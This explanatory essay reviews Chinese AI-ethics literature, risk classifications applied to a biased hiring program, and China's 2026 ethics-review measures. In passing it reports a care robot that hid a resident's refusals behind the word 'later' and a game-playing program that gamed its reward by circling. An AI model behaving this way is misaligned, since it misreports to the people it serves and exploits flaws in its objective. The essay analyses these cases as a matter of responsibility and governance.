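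Luo and Li also spread responsibility over a network, and they describe AI's moral status changing in three stages. Weak AI is a tool, and people bear all the responsibility. Strong AI is a collaborator that shares the responsibility. Superintelligence is a "quasi-subject" that may no longer fit human ethics at all. Oddly, they illustrate this last stage with Hangzhou's traffic-light system, although they admit that present AI is still far from being a true moral subject.

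Luo and Li's main argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. Following the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, they say that technology mediates moral life by making some things more noticeable and others less so, and by inviting some actions and discouraging others. The care robot did this when it replaced "no" with "later", which left the nurse with nothing to respond to. Most of the duties they propose still fall on people. They say designers should assess such effects beforehand, users should stay critical and report problems, and institutions should audit the systems. In practice this is close to Yan's position, although they don't cite her among their eighteen references. Their paper and the others are best read as positions in the same dispute, not as replies to her.

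Luo and Li's discussion of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, also shows that "nobody foresaw it" is not always a valid excuse. The law requires drivers to supervise the system constantly, and Tesla has stressed after accidents that it is only a "Level 2" system, which needs such supervision. But the name "Autopilot" encourages trust, and drivers become less alert after long use. A company that knows this can foresee that drivers will be inattentive, even if it cannot foresee a particular crash.

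The same reasoning narrows the gap in the nursing home. The makers needed to know only that a learning system may find unwanted ways to please people, not that this robot would write "later". The home needed to know only that missed heart tablets are dangerous. A weekly count of the tablets left in the robot would have revealed the problem by the seventh day. Failing to count them is an ordinary human fault, and on a view that makes people responsible, we can identify who was at fault as long as somebody had the job of counting.

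Some harm would remain even if everyone had checked carefully. Nobody may deserve blame for it, as doctors sometimes say when a properly tested medicine has an unknown side effect. The resident still has a hospital bill, and the law can require the manufacturer to pay it without proof of fault because the manufacturer profits from the robot and can insure against such losses. Calling the robot a moral agent would add little. It might add more if a future robot could understand the resident's complaint and change its conduct in response, but somebody would still have to check that it had.

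## Citations, later classifications and Chinese rules

### Who has cited the papers

Xie Hongming, Chen Liang and Yang Yingnan (2019) cite Yan and Ma twice in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?*, a review of research on AI's ethical conflicts. They submitted the review in January 2019, less than six months after the 2018 paper came out.

One citation appears in a list of possible reasons why AI systems fail. The reviewers credit Yan and Ma with the idea that the technology is uncertain, so people can hardly predict or quantify its results. They also consider whether the cause is that machines now learn and act without human help, or that human reason is limited. The reviewers neither adopt nor reject Yan and Ma's idea because, they say, scholars have not agreed on an answer.

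In the other citation, Xie Hongming and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the worry that AI may cause mass unemployment in labour-intensive and repetitive work, which would lower incomes, open a new gap between rich and poor and lead to unrest. If the reviewers report the paper correctly, unemployment is at least part of the explanation missing from the abstract.

The reviewers then argue that AI will not fundamentally threaten employment. Steam engines replaced many workers but created more jobs than they destroyed, and the reviewers expect people and machines to work together in smart factories. They don't present this as a reply to Yan and Ma. They also concede that some workers will not manage the change, that labour will lose bargaining power against capital, and that a "useless class" may appear. Inequality could therefore grow even if total employment held up, so most of the worry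 about rich and poor remains.

Five other works on the subject do not cite Yan Kunru at all. They are Hou's survey, Weng's paper on safety limits, and three that are new here:

- Wang Yanyu (2020), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Research*
- Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu (2024), *Research on User Ethics in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*
- Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), *A Review of Ethical Issues and Governance Strategies in Artificial Intelligence*

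Sun and colleagues cite Xie Hongming and colleagues only for a method of charting research over time. None of the six works cites the 2019 paper on robot ethics.

These absences don't mean much individually. Hou set out to present notable topics, not to cover everything, and Sun and colleagues drew their 1,502 articles from Web of Science, which indexes few Chinese philosophy journals. But one citing work in six doesn't show that the papers were influential either. Showing that would take a dated citation count from a database such as CNKI, the main index of Chinese journals. Similar wording in later authors is also poor evidence of influence, since by 2018 many people wanted rules for designers.

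### One biased hiring program, four classifications

Sun and colleagues use a program Amazon built to rate job applicants as an example of algorithmic discrimination. The program learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down those that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon eventually abandoned it.

Suppose another company uses a similar program, which in one month shortlists 60 of 300 men and 24 of 200 women. That is 20 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women, so a woman's chance is three-fifths of a man's. American regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign of discrimination.

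The 2018 abstract suggests four sources of risk. Wang Yanyu later traced risk to three causes, and *Ethical Risk of AI and Its Governance* sorts it under three technical headings. Lin Xi's *A Taxonomic Analysis of the Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Technological Accelerationism* (2024) sorts it by the type of injustice involved. None of them discusses this company, so the placements below are interpretations.

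| Scheme | Headings | Where the hiring program fits |
|---|---|---|
| Four sources, inferred from Yan and Ma | Technology, designers, users, institutions | Designers chose the old résumés, recruiters trusted the ranking, and nobody had to check it |
| Wang Yanyu | AI's autonomy, its technical defects, outside social causes such as misuse | Mostly technical defects |
| *Ethical Risk of AI and Its Governance* | Algorithm, data, application | Old résumés (data), the penalty on a word (algorithm), rejection without a human reading (application) |
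| Lin Xi | Injustice in representation, distribution and social interaction | "Women's" counts as a mark of weakness; women get fewer interviews; a rejected applicant has nobody to ask |

An investigator can use the four sources to decide whom to question, but they don't show which part of the program an engineer should repair or what kind of wrong the women suffered.

Calling the bias a technical defect seems only partly right. Wang Yanyu classifies a comparable case, COMPAS, as "AI failure", which means that a system cannot perform its set function properly. American courts use COMPAS to predict reoffending. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it was almost twice as likely to label Black people high-risk as white people. But the hiring program may have performed its function very well, if that function was to find people like those the company had hired before. The fault would then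 lie in what the program was asked to do. Wang's outside causes are mainly forms of misuse, and a recruiter who follows the ranking in good faith isn't misusing the program. The company's history of hiring men therefore has no obvious place in Wang's classification.

Wang Yanyu deals better with what machines do by themselves, which the 2018 remedies barely address. In one example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to score more by circling than by finishing the race, and it kept circling even when its boat caught fire and hit others. No user had misbehaved, and the designers had made an ordinary mistake about how to award points. Such cases justify giving autonomy its own heading, because a program that searches for the highest score will also find the gaps in its designers' instructions.

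Wang Yanyu also has less faith in ethics than Yan and Ma do. Wang counted more than seventy existing sets of AI ethics rules. Most lacked detail or penalties, and people treated them as advice. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, several countries developing such weapons opposed formal negotiations on them. Wang wants a separate field of AI risk studies, with forbidden lines of research and legal penalties. Yan and Ma also call for better law, so they and Wang disagree about how much professional ethics can add to it.

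Wang Yanyu notes that China's national AI standardisation group had already used the headings of algorithm, data and application in April 2019. They suit an engineer, who can check each in turn, and so does the remedy in *Ethical Risk of AI and Its Governance*, "continuous risk management". Suppose the company's engineers delete the penalty on "women's", but the share of women shortlisted rises only from 12 to 14 per cent because the names of colleges and sports carry much the same information. A single test of the deleted word would find nothing wrong, but a monthly comparison of the shortlisting rates for men and women would reveal the problem. The scheme's weakness is that its headings don't identify anyone to complain to, so somebody still has to add the names of the people who chose the data.

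Lin Xi's classification starts with the people who lose out. It shows that a woman who loses an interview may also be insulted, and that more interviews would not remove the insult. However, it is of little use for random accidents. Wang Yanyu describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla's driver-assistance system failed to detect a white trailer in strong light. The driver was harmed, but it would be odd to say the car had treated him unjustly.

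Sun and colleagues say that Amazon's program provoked anger, but the study they cite, by Yochanan Bigman and others, found that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. A company may therefore receive fewer complaints about a biased program than about a biased manager, even when the program rejects more women, which is a practical reason to pay attention to the victims.

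### Has research neglected the people who cause risk?

Weng claims that research on AI safety neglects the 主体 ("subject") that creates a risk and looks only at how the risk develops and what results. In one passage, the word means responsible organisations, such as biotechnology developers and network operators, whose liability may be so light that safety rules become mere declarations. Elsewhere it means the AI system, with its opaque algorithms and its tendency to turn small errors into large ones.

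If Weng means organisations and people, the 2018 paper is a counterexample, because it proposes rules for designers and users. One paper cannot refute a claim about a whole literature, but Lu and Cui (2022) provide broader evidence in *Research progress and trend on the artificial intelligence ethics in China*, which identifies the ethical responsibility of the 主体 as one of four main topics in Chinese work. Weng could reply that safety research is a different field from ethics, although Weng's own literature review covers both.

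If Weng means the features of AI systems, that literature review again counts against Weng's view. It discusses a study of such features, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others about a cleaning robot that misbehaves because its designers specified its goal badly. The 2018 abstract gives Weng more support on this reading, since none of its remedies applies to the machine itself.

Weng is more original on penalties. Weng would give development teams lifelong responsibility if their systems cause extreme harm, and would require a deposit proportional to the worst damage a robot could do if it can act physically. Yan and Ma ask only for better laws and don't say how heavy the liability should be.

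Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu complain that discussions of how to govern generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, concentrate on companies and the state and have long overlooked the ethics of users. Yan Kunru and Ma called for regulating users more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, so Chinese AI ethics was already discussing users' conduct before generative AI became popular. Their call doesn't contradict the complaint, which is about generative AI.

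Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu want users to accept duties of their own, which also differs from regulating users. They divide these duties into personal and social ones, and into things to do and things to avoid. Users should check facts an AI gives them and report biased answers. They should not give up their privacy for convenience, trick a system into dropping its safeguards or pass on faked material.

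Their main argument is that designers cannot control what happens later. In one case, somebody used a "one-click undressing" program to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman on the Guangzhou metro into a fake nude. They say such software was originally meant to let women try on clothes online. An appeal to duty would hardly have stopped whoever made the picture, and the law looks like the better remedy there. But such an appeal might have reached some of the people who forwarded the picture without asking whether it was real.

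### The ethics-review measures of 2026

Chinese rules now include several measures of the general kind Yan and Ma proposed. In October 2025 commentators were discussing a draft on AI ethics management. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* dates the public consultation to 7 August 2025 and the final measures to 20 March 2026. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), ten departments issued the measures jointly and the ministry announced them on 3 April. The official title is now 人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法(试行), trial measures for the ethics review of AI and related services.

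Zhu Yue (2025), a legal scholar at Tongji University, explained the draft in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, an article for the *Xinmin Evening News*. It made universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for the ethics of their own AI work. Those with the means were to set up a committee of experts in technology, its applications, ethics and law, which would guide risk assessments, follow projects and train staff. Reviews were to examine five things:

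- fairness
- whether people can control and trust the system
- transparency and explainability
- whether responsibility can be traced
- the qualifications of the staff

The draft also required logs detailed enough to locate a fault and identify the person responsible. Such logs would have helped in the hiring case, where a rejected applicant could otherwise learn only that "the system" had ranked her low.

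The final measures still emphasise fairness and control, and Xinhua adds that reviewers must look at how developers select training data. After the organisation's own review, outside experts must also review three kinds of system: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The experts have 30 days to respond, and follow-up reviews should generally take place at least every six months.

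Of the 2018 proposals, the one for designers has advanced furthest, since developers now face questions about their data and models before and after release. Professional ethics has some practical support from committee training, plans for courses and careers in AI ethics, and help for small firms that cannot easily run reviews themselves. The call for better law has been only partly met, because these are trial measures from government departments, not a statute. But they set a procedure for ethical review, which answers part of Wang Yanyu's complaint that ethical rules were only advice.

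The draft measures largely leave out users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the draft in its English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, as applying to organisations that create AI. A company that only buys a hiring program might therefore escape review. Zhu suggests gradually extending ethical norms to individuals, such as people who become addicted to AI or use it to "revive" dead relatives. Other laws already bind users in some cases. Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu point out that the Civil Code forbids using deepfakes to violate a person's rights in their own image, which would cover the metro photograph.

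The wealth gap and pollution are also hard to fit into such reviews. Under the measures, reviewers are to consider human well-being and sustainable development, according to GMT8 Press, which reprinted them. A committee could ask how much electricity a new model will use, but it could hardly judge how one product will affect incomes across the country.

There is no evidence that Yan and Ma influenced these measures. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces them to government opinions on science ethics from 2022 and general ethics-review measures from 2023, which already relied on institutions to review themselves first. The 2018 proposals were also general enough that officials could have come up with similar ones without reading the paper.

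The developer's own committee would probably make the final decision on a hiring program like Amazon's, because hiring does not clearly belong to any of the three groups that need outside experts. Its members might hesitate to delay a product that their employer wanted to sell. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classes recruitment software as high-risk. China may yet tighten its approach. In May 2026 the ministry began trying out the review system in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination among the growing risks that prompted the trial.
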